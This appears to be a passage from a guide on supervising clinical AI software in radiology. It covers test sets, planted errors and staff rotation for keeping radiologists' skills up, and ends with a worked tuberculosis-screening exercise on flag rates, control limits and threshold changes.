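Test sets are less useful for deciding whether one radiologist is getting worse. If a radiologist's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% between two yearly tests, each with 50 new cancers, they will find 5 fewer cancers on average. But the difference between two tests has a standard deviation of about 4, so a drop of 5 could easily be chance. If ten radiologists all decline by this much and each reads different sets, their combined total will fall by 50 on average, or about four standard deviations. A department can therefore use tests of this size to detect a general decline, but shouldn't use them to judge individuals.

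Organizers can also add **planted errors** to a test set by showing readers some wrong scores along with the right ones. Errors from the hospital's own records are better than invented ones because they resemble what the staff will meet. They should include cancers that the software missed as well as false flags, since readers find missed cancers harder to catch. But Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Readers need to practice a general method of checking, or they will learn to spot only the errors in the set.

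Planting errors in live work is riskier. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Trust did fall in Rainey and colleagues' experiment, where the software was often wrong. One planted error in every 500 examinations would probably do little damage to trust, and a radiologist who reads 10,000 images a year would see about 20. But the system would have to reveal each planted error before the report went out, and a single failure could harm a patient. Until someone has shown that planting errors in live work improves detection, a separate test set is the safer choice.

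In **rotation**, staff take turns supervising the software and reading images, so nobody only watches charts. This spreads knowledge of the software's errors and keeps more people able to take over. Where software reports some mammograms alone, the audit sample is a good place to start rotation. If ten radiologists share 1,250 mammograms a year that no radiologist has read, each reads 125, most of them normal. This checks the software and helps the radiologists remember what normal looks like.

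None of the studies described here tested rotation, and the Polish study gives a reason for caution. Its 19 doctors were already switching between working with and without the software. They each performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without it in the three months after its introduction, but their detection rate fell. If the software really caused that fall, regular unaided work isn't enough by itself to maintain skill. The doctors may also have needed feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, whereas a radiologist who reads first and then sees the score and the eventual diagnosis has a chance to learn from mistakes.

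Most departments would probably do best to have radiologists read some images each week before seeing the machine's reading, take an enriched test once or twice a year, and share the audit work. Residents should read first more often than specialists because they are still building the skill.

### A sample exercise

A lead for AI should be able to solve the following problem with a calculator, and a physicist should be able to check the answer.

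A clinic uses software to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which about 2% of its patients have. In the acceptance test, the software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%. Each of the clinic's three X-ray machines takes 500 images a week. Last week the software flagged 45 images from machine A, 48 from machine B and 93 from machine C. Machine C had received a software update the weekend before. The physicist reran the stored test images, and their scores hadn't changed.

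The clinic also gave laboratory tests to 60 randomly chosen patients whom the software hadn't flagged, and none had tuberculosis. A manager says this proves the software isn't missing anyone, and wants to raise the threshold on all three machines until the total number of flags is back to normal.

1. What share of images should the software flag, and how many of those flags should be right?
2. Could last week's figures be chance?
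3. What is the most likely cause?
4. What does the laboratory check of 60 patients prove?
5. Should the clinic raise the threshold?

**Answer 1.** The software should flag 90% of the 2% who are ill and 8% of the 98% who are healthy:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.018 + 0.0784 = 9.6%

Of these flags, 0.018 / 0.0964, or about 19%, should be right.

**Answer 2.** For 500 images, the upper control limit is

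0.096 + 3 × √(0.096 × 0.904 / 500) ≈ 13.6%

Machines A and B flagged 9.0% and 9.6%, which is normal. Machine C flagged 18.6%, which is far above the limit and very unlikely to be due to chance.

**Answer 3.** The stored images got the same scores as before, so the scoring software hasn't changed. The most likely cause is the update to machine C. The physicist should still ask whether machine C was used for a different mix of patients last week, such as people from an outbreak.

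**Answer 4.** It proves very little. Finding no cases among 60 people is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, which is higher than the 2% rate of tuberculosis among all the clinic's patients. Even if the software flagged people at random, so that 2% of the unflagged patients were ill, the chance of finding no cases in a sample of 60 would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

**Answer 5.** The clinic should not raise the threshold on all three machines, because scores from A and B are normal and a higher threshold there would only mean missing more patients. The clinic could raise the threshold for machine C alone until it flags about 9.6% again, but only if its patients haven't changed. Until the clinic has tested that setting, it is safer to keep the old threshold and accept about 45 extra laboratory tests a week. A radiologist should also read a sample of machine C's unflagged images, because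 the update may have lowered some scores while raising others.

To measure sensitivity on machine C to within 5 percentage points, the clinic needs about 139 confirmed cases. It X-rays about 10 people with tuberculosis on that machine each week, so collecting the cases would take about 14 weeks, even if everyone X-rayed there had a laboratory test. The clinic can't use its old images because they predate the update, but another clinic with the same machine and update may have cases it can share.
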